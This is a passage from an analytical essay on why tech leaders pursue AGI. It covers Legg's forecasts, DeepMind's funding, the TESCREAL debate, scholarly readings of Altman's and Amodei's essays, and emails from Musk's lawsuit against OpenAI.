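Legg had direct ties to the futurist movements. While working as a software engineer, he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. He took this seriously enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate, and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk with the same title to about 50 people at a London meeting of UKH+, a transhumanist group. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) described the talk two days later. The last of Legg's 43 slides set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

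At the end of that year Legg published his reasoning in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He began with a graph of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years. He extended the trend to about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, and concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, which left algorithms as the open question. He drew on evidence from neuroscience that the brain learns partly by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour according to reward, much as some machine-learning programs did. He found the cortex much harder to understand, but guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep learning) and similar methods would be powerful enough to do its job in an AGI.

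Legg turned this into a probability distribution. The most likely year was 2025, but the average was 2028 because he gave some chance to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that equally able people made very different forecasts, so Legg needed to explain why he was so sure. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and neuroscience, as someone who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. He also admitted that the few people who shared his estimate were "quite likely a selection bias", given whom he asked and who bothered to study the subject.

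Legg's argument reads like a forecast, with a method and a margin of error. Kurzweil's book had made him think about the question, but by 2009 he was arguing from computer chips and brain chemistry. He had little to gain from his answer. Most of the AGI researchers he knew did not mention AGI in their papers, he wrote, "for fear of being labelled a crank". This is an unusually clear case of a belief changing a decision, because the forecast came first, the change of career followed, and the money arrived years later. At first the belief changed only Legg's own career, and he bore the risk himself.

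Hassabis told his Stanford audience a different story. As a teenager he "read too much science fiction", along with *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book about minds and machines, and biographies of Alan Turing and Richard Feynman. He loved physics but thought it had too many big questions for one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool to help scientists answer them all. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, quotes Mallaby's judgment that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". The publisher's description of Mallaby (2026) says Hassabis took Silicon Valley's money but stayed outside it and has been furiously critical of it.

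Hassabis needed that money. The few British venture capitalists were "quite confused" by his business plan, which was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. So Legg took him to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded and Peter Thiel helped to fund. Hassabis, then 34, spoke there in August 2010. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him walking to the podium like a man trying to control his nerves. DeepMind (2019) lists the talk under a technical title, "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby, on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

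At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis opened with chess rather than the future of humanity. He talked particularly about the bishop and the knight, which count as equal in value but have different strengths. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) quotes him as saying "I was preparing for that meeting for a year" and reports that he knew Thiel loved the game. Thiel invited the three founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. These details come from a *New York Times* investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reprinted as *Ego, fear and money*.

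If Hassabis spent a year preparing, he went to California largely because he could find an investor there who would take him seriously. He used the movement to raise money, and Thiel may have used it similarly, to find investments. The LessWrong review says that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because the investment was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds it bizarre that anyone could have thought AGI mainstream in 2012. Being too mainstream is also an odd reason for a true believer to stop investing, since AGI would be just as important if more people recognized its importance.

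It is unclear whether DeepMind would have existed without this milieu. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a forum post from within the AI safety community, raises the same question about several labs and lists the Summit among the ways the community helped them. Hassabis says that he would have worked on AI anyway, in a university if necessary. But a university could not easily have done what DeepMind did. The company's first project was a program that learned the video game Pong from the screen's pixels, and for months it did not win a point. With the money running out, Hassabis wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. A company with less patient backers might have closed at that point.

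The clearest conflict between belief and money came in 2014, when DeepMind was for sale and Facebook offered more than Google. According to the LessWrong reviewer's summary of Mallaby, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Someone who really believed that AGI matters more than anything else would make that choice. But it was not very costly, since Google paid more than $500 million. Google had also credibly promised enough computing power, which an ambitious founder would have wanted even without that belief.

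Legg screened job applicants for their beliefs about AGI. He told TIME that he would raise its timing and risks with them to "see how they react to it", since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Even so, only about 600 people, roughly a quarter of the staff, belonged to his internal AGI group in 2023.

### Yudkowsky's influence on people who ignored his advice

In a 2023 Twitter post, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and helped DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously. The claim about DeepMind is consistent with the accounts of the Summit. But Altman was teasing an opponent. He wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it, knowing that Yudkowsky would hate the compliment.

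Even so, the influence was probably real. Yudkowsky spent the 2000s arguing that superintelligence was possible and would be the most important event in history, and he built a forum, an institute and a conference around the idea. His readers could accept all of this and still reject his later conclusion that nobody should build it, as Altman evidently did.

Yudkowsky's effect on AI founders is hard to determine. He persuaded some of them that AGI was worth their careers, which increased the number of people trying to build it, but he did not persuade them that it would be dangerous for them to be the ones building it. Any explanation of Altman's decisions based on Yudkowsky's ideas must therefore include why Altman accepted the first idea but not the second. Ambition is an obvious possible reason.

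### The Californian Ideology

In their 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that Silicon Valley had merged the hippies' love of personal freedom with the free-market economics of the New Right. People who held this ideology believed that computers would make individuals powerful and that governments would only get in the way. Barbrook and Cameron thought this was wrong and hypocritical, because the technology industry owed much of its success to public money, including military spending on the internet's predecessor.

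The historian Fred Turner explained where the mixture came from in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He follows Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* was a guide to tools for people living on communes in the late 1960s. Many of these people had given up on politics and hoped to change society by changing how they thought and what tools they used. They also adopted the idea that people, machines and nature are all systems that process information. This idea came from cybernetics, a science of control and feedback with roots in wartime weapons research. When the communes failed, Brand and his friends began to place the same hope in computers, first through an early online community called the WELL and then through the magazine *Wired*. By the 1990s, the computer had changed from a symbol of military bureaucracy to one of personal liberation, and *Wired* was giving favorable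 coverage to politicians who wanted deregulation.

This lineage fits Andreessen much better than TESCREAL does. His faith in markets, his hostility to regulators and his view that building things is a moral act could all have appeared in *Wired* in 1995. It also explains a general readiness to take risks with other people's institutions. It explains much less well why anyone would choose to build AGI in particular, since people who held the Californian Ideology were content for decades to make personal computers, web browsers and online shops. It also doesn't explain why some founders say their own product might kill everyone, which libertarians selling browsers did not say about theirs.

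The two lineages also overlap. The extropians wanted immortality and uploaded minds, but they were also keen libertarians whose founding principles included "spontaneous order", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for what markets produce without a planner. Thiel, a libertarian investor, paid for a conference on the singularity. It seems plausible that, roughly, the futurists supplied the goal and the Californian Ideology supplied the view that private companies should pursue it without asking permission. DeepMind does not fit this account neatly, since its founders stayed in London and Suleyman had been a progressive activist.

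### Objections to the lineage, and replies

The most common complaint about TESCREAL is that it groups people who want to accelerate AI with people who want to ban it. Torres replies that "family disputes can be vicious". In Torres's view, effective altruists and accelerationists disagree about timing, because effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, quotes Torres's conclusion that the two groups' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

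The dispute within the family has become vicious. After a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate in the spring of 2026, Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult" for radicalising him, while Yudkowsky condemned the attack but put some of the blame on accelerationists. Torres's reply underrates timing, which is nearly the whole practical question. Someone who wants superintelligence in a thousand years and someone who wants it next year will vote, invest and choose jobs in opposite ways.

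In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan defends a more limited version of the idea by imagining how we might explain American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers, and we would call these shared beliefs "liberal democracy". Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligence should spread among the stars. Brennan also lists the assumption that "the future is going to get very strange very quickly", but this fits badly with a later comparison of Andreessen's expectations to the arrival of the internet.

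Brennan's main criticism is that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part. An effective altruist can accept that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Often they don't need longtermism either, because if AI might kill everyone within 30 years, concern for people already alive is enough reason to work on preventing it. Brennan concludes that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. This is right about people who fear AI, but less obviously so about people who build it because they hope for a paradise. Torres asks what would be "off the table" for them if the end is paradise and can justify the means. Brennan replies that Torres has mostly found these movements raising funds, advising governments and learning to talk to journalists, as all movements do. That was a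 good reply about charities and think tanks. Building frontier models is a bigger undertaking, though companies have commercial reasons for it that charities do not.

The claim about eugenics raises a different problem, because an idea's origin is weak evidence of what motivates people who hold it today. Huxley was also the first head of UNESCO and helped found the World Wildlife Fund, but his role does not suggest that today's conservationists are eugenicists. Gebru and Torres also argue that discriminatory attitudes persist among people building AGI, which requires evidence about those people. Even if such attitudes do persist, they would do more to explain how AI systems treat minorities than why anyone risks billions of dollars on AI.

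Another difficulty is that the goal is older than most of the movements in the bundle. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, two years before Huxley popularised "transhumanism". Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually outstrip people and take control. Hassabis names Turing as one of his heroes and does not mention the extropians. This history supports Lazar's complaint that TESCREAL ignores other strands in the history of AI. Gebru and Torres could reply that most of the field later gave up on the original goal while futurists held on to it, and Legg's remark about cranks supports that reply.

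Lazar also says that scholars have rarely engaged with TESCREAL because its inventors use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres answers that the concept is relatively new and increasingly used, and that there is "good reason to be a bit upset" about movements that are so powerful and often racist. The quarrel may explain why little has been written about the thesis, but it doesn't affect whether the thesis is true.

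Brennan adds in a footnote that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres accept this. Globaia, an educational non-profit, notes in its summary of their paper that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to the ideologies, and that the thesis is about what drives the race to AGI. This is a fair answer, because the leaders of a project can have aims that most people working on it do not share. But the thesis then depends on the motives of a few dozen leaders. Of the two DeepMind founders whose reasons are best documented, it fits Legg very well and Hassabis only in part.

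### AGI as a goal in China

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, fits the thesis less easily. He made his money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and used it to buy thousands of advanced chips before American export controls took effect. In interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he described AGI as DeepSeek's goal and expected to see it within his lifetime. He cited curiosity and national pride as reasons, and thought Chinese companies had spent too long copying other people's inventions and should start contributing their own. He was in no hurry to make money from the models and doubted that venture capitalists, who need a way to cash out, would want to fund such research.

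These interviews show no sign of Kurzweil, LessWrong or effective altruism. Another Chinese leader, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the retail and cloud company Alibaba, told investors in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective. Wu answers to shareholders and sells computing power, so he has a clear commercial motive. Liang funded DeepSeek largely from his own business, which suggests he acted more from conviction. If so, his conviction was about science and his country, and it led him to much the same decision as the believers in California.

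Gebru and Torres could argue that the ideas reached China indirectly. DeepSeek's researchers learned from papers published by American and British labs, and picked up the term "AGI" from them. People do adopt goals this way, just as governments built railways without having met the engineers who first proposed them. Liang also founded DeepSeek in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AGI a respectable aim for any large technology company. His example is therefore weak evidence of who would have pursued AGI in 2010, when Hassabis could not find a British investor who understood the plan.

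## What leaders' published essays show

In September 2024 Altman posted "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on his website. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October and was about ten times as long. Both essays describe how AI might transform civilisation rather than announce a product, so they are an obvious place to look for what the two men believe.

Altman wrote in an essay that humanity had discovered an algorithm that could really learn, and that it improved with more computing power and data. According to VentureBeat, he thought it could help people repair the climate, settle space and complete physics. His boldest forecast was that superintelligence could be "a few thousand days" away (Morris, 2024). Two thousand days from the essay's publication end in early 2030 and five thousand in 2038, so the forecast will be hard to disprove. *OpenAI boss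 predicts "age of intelligence"*, published by heise online, highlights his warning that computing power must become cheaper, or people may fight wars over AI and the rich may keep it for themselves.

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asks what they could do in five to ten years. He thinks biology has perhaps one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or read DNA, and that these discoveries produce more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often years later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. So he expects that many more talented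 researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, even though cells would still grow at their own pace.

### How scholars read the essays

The scholars who have studied these essays use critical discourse analysis, a method for finding out how language supports or challenges power. They mostly set aside whether the essays' arguments are right. In the linguist Norman Fairclough's version of the method, an analyst describes a text's vocabulary and grammar, interprets how the author produced it and how readers might understand it, and then looks for an explanation in the society around it.

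Altman writes that "we", meaning all of humanity over thousands of years, have figured out how to "melt sand", make it into computer chips and end up with AI. An analyst would point out that a few companies and their investors made most of the recent decisions, and that Altman presents those decisions as everyone's achievement by writing "we".

The scholars also borrow two ideas from the sociology of technology. One is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea to compare countries, including the United States, whose government promoted nuclear power under the slogan "Atoms for Peace". The other is the sociology of expectations, which is about how promises help to fulfil themselves. If a company announces that it will build AGI, investors give it money and engineers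 apply to work there, which makes AGI more likely. This works even if the person making the promise doesn't believe it, as long as the investors and engineers do.

### Fourteen texts and two scores

Critics of discourse analysis complain that analysts choose the passages that suit their politics. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to be more systematic and started with a list of 19 people, the "AI executive elite". It consists of the chief executives and technology chiefs of Nvidia and the five largest generative AI companies, the managing partners of four big venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk, who were included for their influence.

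Pérez-Urbina searched for blog posts, op-eds and book chapters of at least 750 words, published since 2017, and found 32. He kept the seven authors who had written the most and most often, and chose two texts by each. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Google's Sundar Pichai, Suleyman (by then at Microsoft), and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that qualified, so the sample omits two of the most influential AI leaders.

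Pérez-Urbina searched the 14 texts for a "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. The doctrine has four parts, each named by an earlier critic. "Tech goggles" are the habit of seeing a social problem as a technical one, and "solutionism" is the assumption that the problem has a single fix. "Techno-chauvinism" is the conviction that technology is always the best fix, and the "cult of technology" is an almost religious confidence in what technology will achieve. A person with all four might decide that unequal schools suffer from a shortage of good explanations, propose an AI tutor for every child, dismiss hiring more teachers as a worse solution, and expect the tutors to end ignorance.

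To measure this, Pérez-Urbina labelled the sentences that support or oppose the doctrine and counted the labels per thousand words, giving some kinds of label double weight. The adherence score is the total for the doctrine minus the total against it. The balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, so it runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly divided one.

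In the paper's worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress and four that overvalue efficiency, or three and two per thousand words. The first rate counts double, which gives 6 + 2 = 8, and 2 points for replies to critics bring the total to 10. If the total against the doctrine is 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. With these scores, the writer favours the doctrine but gives the other side a fair amount of room.

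Ten of the 14 texts combine the promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination helps justify enormous investment because it makes AI look both wonderful and unstoppable. But the leaders differ widely. The remarks Amodei prepared for a 2023 summit on AI safety scored most strongly against the doctrine.

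At the other extreme, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledges no concerns about AI, and it dismisses more of them than any other text. "Our enemy is the Precautionary Principle," Andreessen writes, claiming it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire. He seems to make no effort to reassure regulators, which could mean he is sincere. But he also invests in AI companies, and the manifesto is a good advertisement to founders who don't want investors to ask about risk.

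Pérez-Urbina also reports that the leaders became more polarised, and mostly more enthusiastic, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text. Pérez-Urbina proposes as causes technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety campaign of early 2023, when only one of the 19 leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause.

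The evidence for this shift is thin. Only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT and one from after. Both became much more enthusiastic, but Pichai's first text was a newspaper article in favour of regulation and his second was a blog post for a summit on innovation. Taneja's texts both came before ChatGPT, and the other four authors' texts all came after it. Pérez-Urbina notes that four of the five texts with the most "cult of technology" came after ChatGPT. But ten of the 14 texts did too, so we would expect three or four by chance.

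The scoring also favours finding the doctrine. An author gets points for adherence by answering a worry about AI with a counter-argument, even a correct one, or by proposing a technical remedy, even though some of AI's problems are technical. In all 13 texts that acknowledge a risk, the author then manages, justifies or resolves it in a way that favours technology. Pérez-Urbina calls the habit of answering risks with more technology "particularly insidious". But most people who write to persuade follow a problem with a solution, and the study does not compare these leaders with executives from other industries.

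### Two verdicts on Amodei's essay

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays and found the same four rhetorical moves in both. The first is "self-exemption", in which the author rejects the role of prophet but still makes prophecies. Amodei criticizes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts that human lifespans may double.

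Barkett calls the second move "teleological naturalization", which means presenting AGI as the next stage of history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age, the Industrial Age and then the Intelligence Age, and he reduces decades of disputed research to "deep learning worked". "Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a risk and then fitting it into the optimistic account. Altman mentions lost jobs but adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. "Implicit indispensability" means describing a future that people can reach only through the company's work, without mentioning the company's profits or competitors.

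Altman and Amodei run rival companies and differ in reputation and attitude to risk, so they had reasons to sound different. Barkett concludes that they sound alike largely because of their position. The head of a company building a powerful, lightly regulated technology needs the public to accept the company's authority, and this kind of vision makes that authority seem natural.

A simpler explanation is that the two men believe similar things. They were colleagues at OpenAI, and any two people who expect superintelligence soon are likely to write that it is coming and will change the world. Barkett accepts that imitation or market pressure may also have played a part, and has no contrasting case to test the theory against. Pérez-Urbina's results partly make up for this by showing that people can write this way without running a lab. Only eight of those 14 texts are by people who run AI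 developers, so at least two of the ten that combine utopia with technological progress must be by venture capitalists.

Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Amodei's essay. Pérez-Urbina calls it "Benign Techno-Optimism", meaning that Amodei has high hopes for technology but thinks people and institutions must steer it. Barkett thinks Amodei's caveats only make his prophecy more credible. Barkett's test is reasonable and requires, among other things, that a real caveat narrow the claims that come after it.

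Amodei's discussion of politics passes this test. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He says only that a very difficult strategy "could optimistically lead to" an "eternal 1991", but Barkett emphasises that phrase and reads it as a prediction that democracy will win permanently. Barkett also misquotes Amodei as calling grandiose thinking "quasi-religious", when Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms".

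Barkett's claim about inevitability is better supported. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, unless the risks derail everything. This belief is convenient for someone who runs an AI company, since it implies that AI would arrive even if he stopped, but it could also be true.

Two scholars applied versions of the same method to the same essay and reached nearly opposite conclusions. This is a serious problem for using the method to find out what Amodei believes. He writes that he means his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", and no analysis of his grammar can show whether he does. Pérez-Urbina also says the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs, and recommends interviewing leaders and comparing their words with what their companies do.

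### How vagueness about AGI can be useful

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for AI leaders' promises of a transformed civilisation at some indefinite time. Ordinary hype usually concerns a particular breakthrough or product, and disappointment often follows quickly. Deep hype can keep attracting money and attention for years because nobody can check the promise in the present. Belsunces Gonçalves describes nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI and argues that technology leaders and venture capitalists benefit from all of them.

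| Uncertainty | Example | Use, according to Belsunces Gonçalves |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI is | Researchers disagree about how general it must be | Companies can keep their promises open |
| What it is for | Hassabis hopes for cures, new energy sources and a colonised galaxy | AGI can be the answer to any problem |
| When it will come | Altman's "few thousand days" | It is near enough to need money now and far enough away to avoid blame |
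| What it is worth | Microsoft and OpenAI's $100 billion threshold | Investors can imagine huge returns without a clear business model |
| Who should govern it | Altman warned the Senate about AI and also launched Worldcoin, an identity system for the AI age | The same people sell the problem and the solution |
| What it does to the economy | Cheap goods, or mass unemployment | The gains look certain and resistance looks futile |
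| What it does to world power | Comparisons with nuclear weapons | Companies become strategic assets |
| Whether humanity survives | Warnings of extinction | A few "responsible" people should keep control |
| What is right | Andreessen's claim that delay is a form of murder | Building AI becomes a duty |

Belsunces Gonçalves argues persuasively that a vague definition of AGI lets founders promise it to many audiences. A drug company, a general and a pension fund will each imagine something different.

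The theory is too hard to refute, though. Under it, a near date for AGI creates urgency, a distant one avoids accountability, and hope and fear both attract investment. If anything a leader says about AGI counts as hype, we can't use the theory to recognise an honest forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that leaders often move their dates to suit funding and competition, but also cites Legg's 2011 estimate of an even chance of AGI by 2028. That is close to what Legg had written in 2009, before DeepMind existed.

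Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements in the paper. The paper wrongly places the March 2023 pause letter six days after a Senate hearing that took place in May. The claim that AGI is "almost entirely speculative" is also harder to defend now. Axios reported that by January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

### Essays as advertisements

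Many readers took Altman's "The Intelligence Age" for a sales document. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called it "an investor pitch in the shape of a philosophical essay" and said Altman was really talking to people with billions of dollars to spare. OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion at the time. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, wondered whether Altman wanted to help close the deal, wanted to get ahead of a backlash against it, or "just" had some time on his hands.

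On this reading, the essays are signals to investors and regulators. Talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of helping humanity makes strict regulation less likely. This would also explain why Altman and Amodei sound alike, since both need money from similar investors and goodwill from the same governments.

Barkett replies that the signalling account is correct but incomplete, because it assumes that leaders start with fixed interests and choose their words to serve them. Barkett argues that writing such an essay also helps to create a new role, the authorised steward of humanity's technological future, which brings its own interests. People who would not normally consult a software executive about the fate of democracy might consult someone known as this kind of steward. If Barkett is right, forcing companies to disclose their financial interests would do little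 to limit their authority.

The essays may well do this, but that does not explain why Altman wrote his. He might want to be a steward because it is profitable, because he enjoys the status, or because he sincerely thinks he would be good at it.

In economics, a signal is informative only if it would be hard to fake. "The Intelligence Age" would have been easy to write whether or not its author believed it. Pérez-Urbina quotes a book in which Taneja and his co-author say that investing for financial returns and investing for positive impact are "now the same thing". This makes motives even harder to infer, because an investor who thinks this never has to choose between profit and principle, so we never see which one he would choose. An AI leader who publicly asked for limits on his own business would give us better evidence of what he believes.

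### What Altman and Amodei wrote later

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) mostly kept to the earlier pattern. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He said that people with these two things could theoretically have anything else, and mentioned "good governance", which is most of the political problem, only as a condition in parentheses.

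But Altman also departed from the pattern. He wrote that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, which are much easier predictions to check than "a few thousand days". He also called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", whereas Barkett had found that Altman kept the company in the background.

Readers with quite different views of AI agreed that Altman was trying to persuade them. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, written for enthusiasts of economic growth, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". *Thanks For the Memos*, written in the belief that things will go badly by default, thanks Altman for sharing his thoughts and then accuses him of false reassurance. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens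 many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches", but allows that he may believe them.

Altman's vision has since spread within OpenAI. In August 2026 the company launched a blog called Intelligence Age. Ball (2026) explained in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that its writers would ask how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights. This gives some support to Barkett's idea that a leader's vision can become an institution's, though employees can adopt Altman's phrase without adopting his beliefs. OpenAI has also drawn on Altman's personal authority by crediting its 2026 document "Our Principles" to him by name, which made it look to TechRadar like a personal mission statement.

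Amodei changed his emphasis more than Altman did in 2025. Axios describes his January 2026 essay as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, written to jar people who underestimate the dangers. He insisted that he was still optimistic, and the essay still followed risk with hope, but most of it was now about the risks. Later in 2026, he called for slower AI development.

Altman then moved in the same direction. In 2024 he had written of a "path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination were settled. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), he and Brockman called it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI but also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They discussed commercial competition openly and wrote that "we must make deliberate choices".

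This change is a problem for Barkett's theory. If running a frontier lab pushes leaders to present AGI as inevitable and hide their commercial interests, Altman should have kept doing so, because he still runs one. Barkett could answer that running a lab now puts different pressures on leaders, as the public has become more worried about AI. The change also doesn't settle whether Altman is sincere. A believer who had become frightened would propose limits, but so would an executive who expected regulation and wanted to help write it. OpenAI gives up very little by proposing a limit until the limit stops it from building something.

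## Private emails, diaries and testimony from OpenAI

Altman and Amodei wrote their essays for the public, but hardly anyone who wrote the documents that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI expected strangers to read them. The documents include emails, text messages, sworn testimony and the private journal of Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Musk filed the suit in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit they had founded with him and getting rich from it.

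Most of the writers still had a reader in mind. An email to a donor, for example, is partly a pitch. The founders were also careful about what they wrote down. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email". Lawyers for both sides chose which documents to show the court, and the documents cover only one company. They are most useful for studying particular decisions, where we can compare what the founders told each other with what each stood to gain.

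### Founding a rival to Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation, according to the court exhibits in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

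Altman's email moves quickly from the forecast that nobody could stop AI to the belief that someone other than Google should build it first. He did not consider that, even if the forecast was right, a new competitor might make Google hurry. The forecast was also convenient for someone who wanted to build AI, as Amodei's talk of inevitability later was. But Altman already had a prestigious job, and a nonprofit was unlikely to make him rich. He had also published blog posts that year about the dangers of superhuman machines. The email is probably a fair account of what he thought, though he probably emphasized Google because Musk was known to fear it.

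Musk's own fear is easier to confirm. In February 2016, when OpenAI already existed and he had nobody left to persuade, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* highlights this passage. In the same message, Musk told Brockman to offer researchers more money, much of it from Musk himself.

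Musk traces this fear to a quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Page hadn't called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). At a party for Musk's 44th birthday, according to Metz and colleagues' *New York Times* investigation, Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to a competition among many kinds of intelligence, which the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity.

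The dates do not fit this story very well. Musk turned 44 at the end of June 2015, a month after Altman's email, and by then he had already agreed to Altman's outline of the project. His biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013, early enough that it could have influenced him. Even so, Altman proposed the company. The quarrel may explain why Musk was so receptive, but he has told the story many times and it casts him as the defender of the human species.

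In June 2015 Altman proposed that five people govern the new organisation: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever this was not obvious. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. In November Musk objected that this muddled their incentives, and thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI nevertheless launched as a nonprofit in December.

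This choice meant that the founders gave up the shares that founders normally get, but it also helped them to hire. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent", and the draft said that the pay was low. Brockman's notes on salaries show that one member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus a little Y Combinator stock. That salary included a rise of $100,000, which Altman had proposed after hearing that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers". He thought the staff were all motivated by the mission but wanted to show that OpenAI would take care of them.

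Selection describes the staff well, because low pay and a grand mission attract people who believe in the mission. Causation fits Altman and Musk best, because it is hard to see why either would have started a nonprofit AI laboratory in 2015 without thinking that AGI was possible and that it mattered who built it.

However, OpenAI's founders put in less of their own money than they said they would. Musk had Brockman announce $1 billion in funding and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", but he gave $38 million. When Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation, he told her Altman was giving $10 million and he himself would give $100,000. Brockman never gave that money. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that Brockman doesn't believe Altman paid either.

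Openness was part of OpenAI's founding mission, but it was also partly a recruitment tool. Fortune (2025) explains that OpenAI planned to publish its technology so that no single company could control AGI. But in January 2016, after a correspondent warned Musk that openness might be dangerous, Sutskever told the other founders that they should share less as they got closer to AGI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever had a sensible safety reason for sharing less later, but researchers who joined because of OpenAI's openness might have wanted to know that he favored reducing it.

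### Who would control AGI

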